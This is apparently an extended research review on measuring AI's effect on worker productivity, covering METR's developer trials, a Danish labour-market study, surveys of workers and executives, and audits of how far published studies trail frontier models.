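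The 26% is therefore likely to be far too low as an estimate of how much more code developers produce with AI today. But Cui and colleagues counted pull requests, and Demirer and colleagues found that supervised agents increased pull requests by 65% but releases by only 20%. Reading the 26% as a gain in finished software would therefore already put it above the gain measured for supervised agents.

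## Experienced open-source developers, tested in 2025 and again in 2026

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reported that experienced programmers took 19% longer over their tasks when they could use AI, whereas the studies of programmers described so far found that AI raised output. METR, the organisation behind the time-horizon measure, ran the trial and began a second one with newer tools in August 2025. The second trial produced no reliable estimate, largely because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

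### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

METR recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The projects were about ten years old on average, with 1.1 million lines of code, and most had strict standards for new code.

Each developer listed jobs the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split any that would take more than about two hours. They forecast how long each job would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI on that job. Every developer therefore worked under both conditions, so differences in skill between developers mattered less. Because developers defined the jobs in advance, they also could not make AI look better by splitting the same work into more pieces,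 which is a risk in studies that count pull requests.

On tasks where METR allowed AI, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, an AI code editor for which METR supplied subscriptions and basic training. METR checked which models developers chose in 44 screen recordings of these tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared in 34% of the recordings, its "thinking" mode in 25%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 23% and GPT-4o in 11%. Developers used no AI beyond autocomplete in about a sixth of the recordings.

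The lag at testing was close to zero, because developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025 and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February. That model scored only half a point below OpenAI's o1 on the ECI. The paper appeared in July 2025, about four months after most of the work, whereas the first papers on the GPT-3 assistant and on Copilot took 22 and 17 months.

### Slower with AI, against every forecast

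Developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Becker and colleagues estimated the effect with this equation:

log T_i = α + β·AI_i + δ·log F_i + ε_i

T_i is the time task i took; AI_i is one if the developer could use AI and zero if not; F_i is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, which stands in for the task's difficulty; and ε_i is again the unexplained remainder. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1, so a positive value means tasks took longer with AI. Tasks in the AI group took 34% longer on average, but by chance they were also slightly harder. Adjusting for difficulty reduces the difference to 19%, with a 95% interval from +2% to +39%.

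None of the groups METR asked had expected this slowdown. Before the work, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. METR also described the design and the projects to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts and offered to pay them for accurate predictions. The economists predicted a cut of 39% and the machine-learning experts 38%. For a job that takes 100 minutes without AI, the economists' prediction works out to 61 minutes with AI and the developers' later estimate to about 80, but the measured time was 119.

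The developers reported their own times, but screen recordings showed nearly the same slowdown on the same tasks, 25% compared with 24% from the self-reports. Three-quarters of the developers were slower with AI. The trial's weakness is its small number of developers. When Becker and colleagues used a method that also accounts for chance in which developers were sampled, the interval became somewhat wider. Since the lower end was only +2%, the trial is better evidence against a large speed-up than for a slowdown of any particular size.

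Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI and may have used it where it did not help. They knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them more on the kinds of task they knew best. The projects were large and complicated, and much of what contributors needed to know was not written down. The tools were also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to the AI's code.

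Some of these explanations will go out of date sooner than others. Better models make fewer mistakes and handle larger projects, but developers still know their projects from years of work on them. Becker and colleagues expected that more reliable or faster AI could speed up the same developers on the same projects. They also had early evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often write the core of a solution but left out tests or documentation.

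### The second trial

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 24 February 2026) describes METR's second trial. Ten of the original developers returned, and 47 new ones joined from a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones. Together they completed more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. METR again let developers choose the tasks and randomly selected those on which they could use AI, but now paid them $50 an hour. By then many open-source developers had started using coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

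METR (2026) reports "a speedup of -18%" for the returning developers. The minus sign means that tasks took 18% less time with AI. The last column of the table converts each change in time into tasks completed per hour.

| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Tasks per hour with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, February to June 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 16% fewer |
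| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 22% more |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 4% more |

Both intervals in the second trial include zero, so neither result alone rules out that AI made no difference. The change between the trials is somewhat clearer. If the estimates for the first trial and for the returning developers were independent, they would differ by about 2.3 standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance. But they are not independent, because the ten returning developers were among the original 16, and those ten may differ from the six who did not return.

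METR concluded that AI probably sped up developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data are "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a summary for general readers, makes a slightly stronger claim. It says the new data suggest that newer models "cause material acceleration", but then describes the method as unreliable.

### Who and what was missing

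METR distrusts the estimates mainly because of two selection effects. More developers turned the study down because they did not want to do half of their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason. One described avoiding tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two.

A study can miss some of the gain from AI if developers withhold tasks from it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI halves the time on five of them but makes no difference to the rest. Across all ten, AI cuts the time by 25%. If the developer withholds three of the five tasks on which AI helps, the study measures a cut of only 14%, and if the developer withholds all five, it measures none. The study also understates the gain if the developers who benefit most from AI don't take part.

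This argument assumes that developers know where AI helps them. In the first trial, they misjudged even the direction of AI's effect, but they were better at ranking tasks by how much AI would help. AI did not slow them on the third of tasks where they had forecast the largest savings, and the slowdown grew as the forecast savings shrank. AI therefore probably helped more than average on the tasks that developers withheld because they expected a great deal from it.

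A second objection is that people may prefer to work with AI because it is less tiring, even when it is no faster. Some participants in the first trial said that it took less effort, and 69% of them kept using Cursor afterwards although the tools had slowed the group down. To the extent that developers stayed away because they didn't want to lose that comfort, their absence would hide less of a speed-up. METR's surveys and interviews suggest that developers stayed away mainly because they expected AI to make them faster than before, but the lower pay probably also drove people away, and the trial cannot separate the two causes.

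Other problems have a less certain effect on the estimates. Developers who run several agents at once, or do something else while an agent works, find it hard to say how long any one task took. Some did different kinds of work with AI, or produced code of a different quality. Some left tasks unfinished when METR assigned them to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. METR judged these problems less serious than the developers and tasks missing from the study. It thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the speed-up for these developers. It notes that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing, which limits the error. However, the missing developers include the heaviest users of AI.

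In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an independent analyst who writes as TFD used METR's published data to look for differences between tasks and between developers. TFD found an average speed-up of 6% across the whole sample. The speed-up was 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The developer who appeared to gain most had a speed-up of 25%.

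TFD then roughly adjusted for the missing tasks and developers, assuming that half of each were absent. It gave the missing tasks the extra gain seen on tasks with large expected savings, and the missing developers the largest gain of any developer in the sample. The result is a speed-up of about 20%. TFD did not offer this as a best guess. It reported no margins of error and chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it gave larger differences. Heavy users who stayed away could also have gained far more than anyone who took part. The calculation mainly shows that adjusting for a plausible amount of selection could raise a small measured gain to a moderate one.

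### The control group disappears

The first trial contained an early sign of this problem. Becker and colleagues noted in 2025 that developers who relied heavily on AI might be less likely to join, though nobody had raised this during recruitment. After the trial, one participant said he would probably not take part again because he did not want to give up AI on half of his work. Microsoft's experiment had already ended early because the control group wanted Copilot.

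A randomised trial of AI needs people to work without it. As AI becomes more useful, those people give up more, so researchers must pay more to recruit them. The study also takes longer. At $50 an hour, a task that takes two hours with AI costs the study $100, and the same task costs $1,000 if it takes 20 hours by hand. METR's costs rose less than this suggests only because it cut the hourly rate, which probably made recruitment harder still.

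The lag can therefore grow even if researchers work quickly and journals stop delaying papers. METR published its result on early-2025 tools within months, but when it tried to replace that result, newer tools had made the old method unreliable. The estimate with the clearest design was still the one based on Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR published its update exactly one year after the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

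Trials recruit most easily where workers expect little from AI, so the trials that succeed will tend to cover people and tasks that gain less. Randomised evidence alone would then understate the gains from AI, even if every study used the newest model.

### The 19% after February 2026

METR (2025) called the slowdown a "snapshot" of early-2025 AI in one specific setting. Becker and colleagues also said their evidence did not show that AI fails to speed up most developers, or that it would not soon speed up the developers they had studied. Early readers had less reason to worry that the result was out of date, since it was only months old when Fortune (2025) reported on 20 July that AI had slowed skilled programmers.

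People kept citing the 19% figure without its date after METR published the new data. On 24 July 2026, the Chinese portal Sina carried an article headlined *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%*, or "Writing code with AI lowers developers' efficiency by 19%". The headline applies a result from one group of developers and a few models to AI in general. It also presents a 19% increase in time per task as a 19% drop in efficiency, when the increase means 16% fewer tasks per hour.

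The trade publication IT Brew also cites METR's finding that some developers took 19% longer with AI. Its article *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* covers Demirer and colleagues' 2026 study of GitHub and mentions the METR finding as earlier evidence against the tools. The article describes the finding accurately but omits the date of the tools METR tested and METR's later results, so a reader would naturally compare the 19% with measurements of agents released a year later.

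Readers who found the update could still misread it. *Vibe Coding* (2026), an August 2026 review of research on AI programming, states that the follow-up left the estimate for the original developers "essentially unchanged". The reviewers apparently read −18% as an 18% slowdown, close to the earlier 19%, when the estimate had actually changed from a slowdown to a speedup. Because reviews serve people who will not read the original studies, this mistake can make the old conclusion look more recent than it is.

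Some posts made the opposite error and presented the 18% as a proven productivity boost. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post of 4 April, warned about them and pointed out that METR itself considered the data too compromised to support that claim. Another blogger, who remembered the first result being "all over the place", had only just come across the February correction when writing *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*. Neither the old number nor the new one should be used as an estimate of AI's current effect on programmers.

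### Measuring without an AI-free group

METR set out six ways to continue in its February update:

1. Run shorter, more intensive trials, perhaps at higher pay, so that more people comply.
2. Study records of how people use AI, such as the roughly 4% of GitHub commits then written by Claude Code.
3. Ask better survey questions and combine them with studies of how people spend their time.
4. Give everyone the same fixed task, with or without AI.
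5. Test how well AI agents complete tasks alone.
6. Assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none.

The last design stops developers from withholding individual tasks but makes recruiting them even harder, since some would have to give up AI entirely. It also needs more developers to detect the same effect, because nobody serves as their own comparison.

METR (2026) had already analysed transcripts of seven of its technical staff working with Claude Code in January 2026, and estimated that they finished the tasks they gave it about 1.5 to 13 times as fast as they would have by hand. METR treats this as a soft upper bound because people give an agent the work it does well, and may use it for tasks they would never have thought worth doing by hand.

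A survey published in May 2026 tried to separate speed from value. METR (2026) questioned 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and doctoral students, between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the medians for three versions of the question were between 1.4 and 2 times.

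METR gives an example of how an estimated speedup can overstate the value AI adds. An academic spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, so the academic seems 3.9 times as fast, although the website may add little to the research.

Even the lower numbers are far above anything in the trials, and there are good reasons to doubt them. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have unusual views on AI. METR examined seven respondents who claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions about value. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

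Survey respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's trial measured a slowdown. They put the figure at 2 for March 2026 and expected 2.5 for March 2027. The survey covered different people and asked about value instead of time, so it doesn't prove that they were wrong about 2025. But the developers in METR's trial also believed AI had helped them, when it had actually slowed them down. The rise from 1.3 to 2 is consistent with real improvement, but respondents may also have exaggerated it in hindsight.

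METR notes that surveys generally show larger gains than experiments, and that the most relevant experiments mostly date from 2024 or earlier, while the surveys date from 2025 or later. The lag may therefore explain some of the gap between the gains workers report and the gains researchers measure. How much is unknown, because only METR's first trial collected both figures for the same people.

In the autumn of 2026, METR instead assessed a whole company, Anthropic, which gave it access to internal data and staff from August to October. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, compares the company's recent progress with its own past, so it needs no comparison group working without AI. Scores for Anthropic's models on the company's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval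 of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Employees reported being about 12 times as productive with the best internal model.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR treated those reports as very weak evidence because employees answered quickly and because faster individuals do not make a company faster by the same amount. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI use, with great uncertainty. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

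The newest design keeps random assignment but drops the group without AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, participants all tried to make the same model-training script run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and allowed eight hours of active work. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

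Participants in such a study may have to give up the newest model, but they can still use AI. The study also directly measures the difference a newer model makes to people who already use AI, which an older study cannot show. It does not show how much either model helps compared with working by hand, so it cannot replace the 19% figure. The result also comes from a single task with an easily measured score. In an experiment on ordinary professional tasks with thirteen models, each year of model progress reduced the time taken by only about 8%.

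## Danish workplaces and the older tools that firms actually use

METR's trials followed a few dozen programmers and became harder to run once many of them refused to work without AI. The economists Anders Humlum of the University of Chicago and Emilie Vestergaard of the University of Copenhagen instead surveyed thousands of Danish workers about chatbots and then looked up what had happened to the workers' pay. They reported in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours, and that users saved an average of only 2.8% of their working time.

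The experiments with support agents and programmers found gains of 15% and 26%, but they took place at companies that had chosen to test a particular tool. The Danish figures cover whatever chatbots workers were using by 2024, whether or not their employers helped them.

### Matching survey answers to pay records

Every Dane has a digital mailbox to which Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, can send a survey. Humlum and Vestergaard invited 115,000 workers in late 2023 and the same number in late 2024, and about 25,000 gave complete answers each time. The 2024 round covered 7,000 workplaces. The workers came from 11 occupations in which a chatbot can speed up at least one typical task, including accountants, customer-support specialists, journalists, office clerks, software developers and teachers. The researchers could match each worker's answers to monthly government records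 of their pay, hours and occupation.

They used difference-in-differences, like the researchers who studied support agents. But no single employer had switched on a tool on a known date, so they took the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as the starting point for everyone. The revised paper, Humlum and Vestergaard's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), gives this equation:

Y_it = α_i + Σ_τ λ_τ·X_i·1{t=τ} + Σ_τ β_τ·A_i·1{t=τ} + ε_it

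Y_it is a worker's outcome in a given month, such as earnings, and α_i and ε_it mean the same as in the equation for support agents. A_i is one for workers who have adopted a chatbot and zero for others. X_i covers occupation, age, gender and experience. 1{t=τ} is one in month τ and zero otherwise, so these characteristics can affect the outcome differently each month. The second sum leaves out November 2022, so β_τ is the gap between adopters and similar non-adopters in month τ minus the same gap in November 2022.

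This step matters because adopters already earned more than comparable non-adopters before ChatGPT, by about 9% if their employers encouraged chatbot use and about 4% without encouragement. A simple comparison of users with non-users would have wrongly attributed these gaps to chatbots.

### Pay and hours

The first version of the paper ruled out average effects on earnings and hours larger than 1%, while the 2026 revision rules out effects larger than 2%. The estimates still centre on zero, so the wider limit reflects lower precision and does not suggest a larger effect. Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect even among people who used chatbots daily, reported saving more than an hour a day or worked for employers that provided both a chatbot and training. Estimates for single occupations are much less precise. In the first version, they generally ruled out only changes above 6%, so a gain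 of a few per cent for software developers, for example, could have gone undetected.

Workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not change their total hours. Early-career employment had fallen in several of the 11 occupations, as it had in the United States, but it fell no faster at these workplaces than at others. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that firms' adoption of chatbots could explain at most 0.14 percentage points of the roughly 0.6-point fall in the early-career share of employment.

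The method would miss an effect that reached everyone equally, such as lower pay for both adopters and non-adopters. Two checks make a large effect of this kind unlikely. The 11 occupations' share of all Danish earnings and hours stayed at about 20%. When asked directly, 97.7% of adopters and 99.5% of non-adopters said that chatbots had not affected their earnings.

Workers who adopted chatbots changed occupation more often than those who didn't. By December 2024, adopters worked more hours in their latest occupation than non-adopters, a difference of about 4% of a full-time job. The earnings of adopters who changed occupation grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. This comparison may overstate the effect of chatbots, because people who change occupation may get a raise with or without AI. Some may also have started using a chatbot because they were new to the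 work.

### Why the time saved did not reach pay packets

Fisher (2025), in *The 13-Minute Reality*, converts the 2.8% into about 13 minutes of an eight-hour day. Humlum and Vestergaard give two reasons this is so far below the experimental results. Experiments have concentrated on the occupations with the most to gain, and many workers lack the training and support that companies provide in experiments.

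Model age does not explain this gap. The support agents who gained 15% used an assistant built on GPT-3, which was older than the chatbots available to Danish workers in 2024. The agents' tool was built for one job and drew on the company's own documents, whereas the Danish workers used general chatbots as they saw fit.

The pay result is also a poor guide to productivity. The first version estimated that only 3% to 7% of workers' productivity gains translated into higher pay. At that rate, which is uncertain and comes from the same data, even a 15% gain in productivity would raise earnings by between 0.5% and 1%, too little for the revised study to detect. Most users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other work tasks.

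In workplaces with no chatbot policy, 8% of chatbot users had taken on new kinds of tasks because of AI, and the share was roughly twice as high where employers promoted chatbots. About a third of the new tasks involved checking AI output or policing its use, as when teachers look for homework written by a chatbot. Some of these tasks exist only because other people use AI, though they may still be worthwhile.

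### A quick study that soon went out of date

| Event | Date | Frontier model at the time |
|---|---|---|
| First survey | November–December 2023 | GPT-4 (March 2023) |
| Pay records end, first version | June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) |
| Second survey | November–December 2024 | OpenAI's o1 (preview in September 2024, full release in December) |
| Pay records end, revised version | December 2024 | o1 |
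| First version appears | April 2025 | OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) |
| Revised version | March 2026 | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) |

The research itself was quick. The economics blog Marginal Revolution published the abstract in its post *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* in April 2025, about four months after the second survey closed.

The lag at testing is harder to measure, because the workers chose their own tools and the study doesn't identify the models behind them. ChatGPT was the dominant product. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) note that employers' customised chatbots were often thin layers on top of ChatGPT Enterprise or OpenAI's programming interface. Firms that build on the interface usually decide when to change models, so their staff may not get a new model when the public does. Even if every worker had used o1, their tools would have been about 14 ECI points behind the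 frontier by February 2026.

Another timing problem in the first version was that its pay records ended in June 2024, months before the second survey asked about chatbot use. Someone who started in September 2024 could therefore count as an adopter without having used a chatbot in any month covered by the pay data. This probably weakened the estimates only slightly, because most adopters had started within a year of ChatGPT's release. The revision's records run to December 2024.

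Humlum told Fisher in November 2025 that he was preparing a new survey for later that year. The March 2026 revision still uses the 2024 survey, as does the research summary of *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* for general readers. The interpretation changed most between the versions. In 2025, Humlum and Vestergaard wrote that their findings challenged predictions of imminent change in the labour market. In 2026, they stressed that employers were reorganising work before any effect on pay or hours appeared. The 2026 abstract no longer gives the average time saving.

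The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), which distributes economists' working papers, lists Humlum and Vestergaard's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2025) under the original paper number and year but with a new title and abstract, so someone who follows an old citation may not realise that the paper has changed. The original title made a claim about "large language models" in general, a category that includes many systems no Danish worker had used by the end of 2024.

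### Current use and possible use

The Danish study is good evidence of how chatbots had affected pay and hours in ordinary workplaces by the end of 2024. It does not test what the best models of that time could have done there, let alone what those of 2026 could do. Researchers take time to publish, and firms take time to adopt new tools and learn to use them. Faster publication would shorten only the first delay.

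The Danish data suggest that employers strongly influence whether workers use chatbots. In workplaces that took no steps on AI, 41% of workers had tried a chatbot for work and 7% used one daily. Where employers encouraged use and provided both a chatbot and training, 93% had tried one and 28% used it daily. Employers did not choose these policies at random, and some may have adopted them because their staff were already keen. But firms of similar age, size and productivity often had different policies, so the policies themselves probably explain some of the difference in use.

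### How much time chatbots could save

In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the gap between possible and actual use of AI across the US economy. They used the 18,796 tasks, across 1,016 occupations, in the US Department of Labor's occupational database. For each task, a language model played a worker being interviewed by a labour economist. It split the task into steps and estimated the time each one takes. It then read a chatbot's answer to a sample request and estimated how many minutes the chatbot would save on each step. They ran every simulation three times and took the median.

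In one simulated programming task, a chatbot saves 25 of the 45 minutes it takes to outline the central algorithm and 10 of the 30 minutes it takes to clarify the requirements in conversation. Wan and colleagues add up such savings and estimate that in 46.6% of occupations, a chatbot could save at least a quarter of the time on at least half of the tasks.

The step-by-step method gives lower estimates than an older approach, in which a language model scores each task against a list of things AI can supposedly do. The older approach estimates that AI saves 80–100% of the time a restaurant host spends taking reservations, while the simulation estimates 0–25%, partly because a chatbot without a connection to the booking system cannot update the waiting list. Under the older approach, 68.7% of occupations would meet the same standard.

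Anthropic publishes data on the tasks people use its chatbot Claude for. Wan and colleagues compared these data with their own estimates of how much time a chatbot could save on each task. They found little or no use of Claude for 5,681 of the 7,159 tasks (79.4%) on which they estimated a chatbot could save at least a quarter of the time. These tasks include calculating revenue and expenses, for online merchants, and administering building contracts, for architects.

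Both sides of this comparison are uncertain. No one timed the tasks behind the estimated savings. Low use of Claude also does not mean low use of AI, since many people do the same work with ChatGPT or a tool built into their office software. Wan and colleagues counted a task as having little use if it made up less than 0.0025% of work-related traffic on Claude's website. If use were spread evenly over all 18,796 tasks, each would get about 0.005%, so a task that few people do could fall below the line even if everyone who does it uses AI. Wan and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper for the usage data but built the simulations partly with GPT-5.2, a newer model, so some of the gap may be growth in use that the older data missed.

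The 79% is best read as a sign of a large gap of unknown size. The estimate of possible savings could also be too low for the newest tools, because it covers only chatbots, not agents that can work inside a company's systems.

Wan and colleagues also found that the most common reason a chatbot would save little time on the remaining tasks was that the work is physical. The main obstacles that a firm could address were privacy rules and proprietary systems that a chatbot can't reach. A more capable model would not remove either obstacle by itself.

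### What workers and executives have reported since

Use of AI at work has grown quickly since the Danish surveys. Economists at the European Central Bank (ECB) analysed a survey of about 20,000 people a month in 11 euro-area countries, not including Denmark. According to Cyprus Mail's *AI use at work doubles in two years, ECB survey finds* (2026), 26% of workers used AI at work in 2024, 41% in 2025 and 52% in 2026. The median user in 2026 reported saving three hours a week, or 7.7% of working time. Because 48.8% of all workers both used AI and saved time with it, the ECB economists estimated that it saved about 3.8% of hours across all workers.

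These savings are much larger than the 2.8% that Danish users reported in 2024, even though the Danish survey covered only occupations in which chatbots should help most. Better models, more practice or more employer support could explain the increase, but so could differences in the surveys' questions and respondents. Both figures are also workers' own estimates, and such estimates proved unreliable in METR's first trial.

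Reported time savings still depended heavily on the task. People who used AI to write or debug code saved almost eight hours a week, but only about 8% of workers used it this way. Many more used it to look things up or edit text, which saved much less time. An average across all workers is therefore a poor measure of how much AI helps with the tasks it handles best.

Executives reported much smaller effects. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. According to American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the survey ran from November 2025 to January 2026, and 69% of firms used AI. Nine in ten of the executives surveyed saw no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. The trade publication People Matters reports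 the figures as 89% for labour productivity and more than 90% for employment.

The question covered the three years to the winter of 2025–26, so the answers reflect both recent tools and those of 2023. A firm that began using coding agents in mid-2025 would have had them for only a few months of that period. Executives may also fail to notice a small gain among the other things that affect output, and those surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the following three years. Adoption can also be shallow. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and a firm counts as a user whether it has rebuilt a department around AI or bought a few subscriptions.

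The pattern of 2024 seems to have lasted in Denmark. A July poll reported in the business newspaper Børsen (Meibom, 2026, *AI er rykket ind i stuen*) found that Danes used AI heavily, although it had yet to make a big breakthrough in their workplaces.

### Slow adoption and fast progress

These low numbers are worth taking seriously as evidence of what AI is doing to the economy. A model that could halve the time a task takes adds nothing to output while the firm's privacy rules bar it from the files it needs. Firms also need time to train staff, connect systems and decide who checks the results. Humlum told Fisher that even the most transformative technologies took decades to make a real difference to the economy. Humlum and Vestergaard compare the present with the early years of computers, when companies invested heavily in reorganising before seeing any gains.

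The same numbers are weak evidence about how fast the technology is improving. The most advanced model went from GPT-4 to o1 between the two Danish surveys, but the estimated effect on pay stayed near zero, so it can't be used to tell the two models apart. An executive's report of no effect has the same limitation, because the model may have been too weak, few employees may have used it, or the gain may have been too small to notice.

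The two delays can also interact. Better models may speed up adoption by making tools worth the trouble of installing. They can help existing AI users without any new decision by the employer, as may have happened when Claude Code users got Claude Opus 4.5. Firms where hardly anyone uses AI would not get this second benefit.

The Danish result is therefore a reasonable starting point for a finance ministry forecasting next year's wages and tax receipts, provided it allows for the growth in AI use since 2024. It would be a poor basis for a company deciding whether a current model can take over a particular job.

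## How far published research trails the newest models

The field studies described so far are among the best known, so they may not be typical of AI research. Three audits from 2026 examined wider sets of papers and measured how old or how weak the tested models were. None of them specifically sampled productivity experiments. Most of the papers they cover test a model by itself, for example on exam questions, and far fewer measure what happens when people work with it. The audits can show how common the lag is across AI research, but applying their numbers to field experiments is an extrapolation.

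*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) covers tests of language models in medicine, programming, law, education, scientific reasoning and other fields. It measures how many ECI points the tested model was behind the frontier when the researchers ran the test. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) covers only medicine and measures how old the newest model named in each paper was when the paper came out. Iacono measured this age in days for studies he picked by hand.

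| Papers audited | Published | Measure | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18,574 tests of language models in many fields | January 2022 to April 2026 | ECI points behind the frontier at testing | Median 10.45 |
| 11,628 medical papers | January 2023 to June 2026 | Age of the newest named model at publication | Mean 6.08 quarters in April to June 2026 |
| 40 hand-picked studies | July 2025 to July 2026 | Age of the newest named model at publication | Median 281 days |

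The age of the model a paper tests can differ from how far the paper trails the frontier. GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year, so a paper published in early 2024 could have tested a model almost a year old without being behind the frontier.

### A gap that depends on guessed dates

Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, for papers with terms such as "ChatGPT" or "large language model" and found 112,303. They kept those that tested a named model on a practical task and reported a numerical result. They used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to identify the qualifying papers from their titles and abstracts and record which models those papers tested. Two people coded a sample by hand to check the results.

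They then calculated a gap for each paper:

gap = ECI of the frontier model on the test date − ECI of the best model tested

Counting only the best model each paper tested favors papers that tested several. Even so, the median gap across the 12,668 papers that could be scored was 10.45 points, and the middle half of papers had gaps between 1.12 and 16.72 points. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, scores 7.9 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. About one paper in six tested the frontier model.

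The weak point of this calculation is the test date, which most papers leave out. Gringras and Salahshoor could read the full text of about a quarter of the papers, and only 18.4% of those said when the researchers ran the test. For all the others, they assumed a test date of 180 days before publication or the model's release date, whichever was later. The result depends heavily on this assumption.

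| Time assumed between test and publication, for papers that give no date | Median gap in ECI points |
|---|---|
| None | 14.84 |
| 180 days (the main estimate) | 10.45 |
| 365 days | 3.83 |
| No assumption: only the 746 papers that state a date and have a scored model | 3.52 |

A longer assumed delay moves the test back to a time when the frontier was lower, so the same model looks closer to it.

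The 746 papers with stated dates require no guesswork, but they are not typical. Dates were given in 28% of medical papers and 5% of programming papers. Papers with accessible full text are also more often from 2023 and 2024, when the gap was smaller than it is now. The figure of 3.52 is therefore probably too low for recent papers.

The 10.45 figure may also be too high. The 180 days roughly match the time from submission to publication, which leaves out the months researchers spend on analysis and writing before they submit. In Iacono's set, the time from testing to publication was about eight months for a study of surgical exams, 13 months for one of AI-detection tools and more than 15 months for one of science education. Preprints come out much faster, so no single delay suits every paper. The typical lag at testing is probably between the two estimates, but the missing dates make it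 hard to be more precise.

The 14.84-point gap compares the tested model with the frontier on the day the paper came out, unless the paper states its test date. It is therefore a rough estimate of the lag at publication, which matters more to readers than the lag at testing. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year between March 2023 and April 2026, so 14.84 points is about 14 months of progress. If researchers typically test models 180 days before publication, about 70% of that lag already exists when they run the test. If they test a year before publication, only about a quarter does, and the rest builds up while they write the paper and wait for it to be published.

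The growth of the gap is more certain than its size. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that the gap widens by 4.07 ECI points with each year of publication, with a 95% interval of 3.75 to 4.45. It widened under every date assumption and on two other scales of model ability. The frontier rose by 12.5 points a year, which implies that the models in published tests improved about two-thirds as fast. The gap did narrow for a time in 2024.

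In papers published in April 2023, the best model was on average 7.6 points below that month's frontier. In papers published in April 2026, it was 22.5 points below. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, was still the most common best model in papers from the first quarter of 2026, and GPT-4 was the second most common that year.

### Weaker versions and unreported settings

Gringras and Salahshoor separate the gap into the age of the model, the choice of a weaker version and the failure to report settings. Companies often sell a small, cheap model alongside a stronger one, such as GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. A team that tests only the weaker model is behind from the start, however quickly it works. Gringras and Salahshoor found 4,014 papers that tested a model when the same company already offered a better one released within 90 days of it. The median difference between the two models was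 12.63 points.

That number depends heavily on the audit's method. The audit included only papers for which a better version existed, so the difference had to be positive. About two-thirds of the pairs consist of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose dates in the data are exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI dates GPT-4's release one day earlier, which would push those pairs outside the 90-day limit and lower the median to 8.54. On another scale, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, the median is zero. Some researchers clearly test weaker versions, but the audit doesn't show how much this adds to the lag.

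The same model can perform very differently depending on how researchers run it. Many recent models have a reasoning mode or can search the web and run code, and researchers can leave these features off. Of 1,044 abstracts about models with a reasoning mode, only 2.2% reported whether it was on, compared with 21.2% of 524 full texts. Only 5.6% of full texts on models that can use tools reported whether the model had access to tools.

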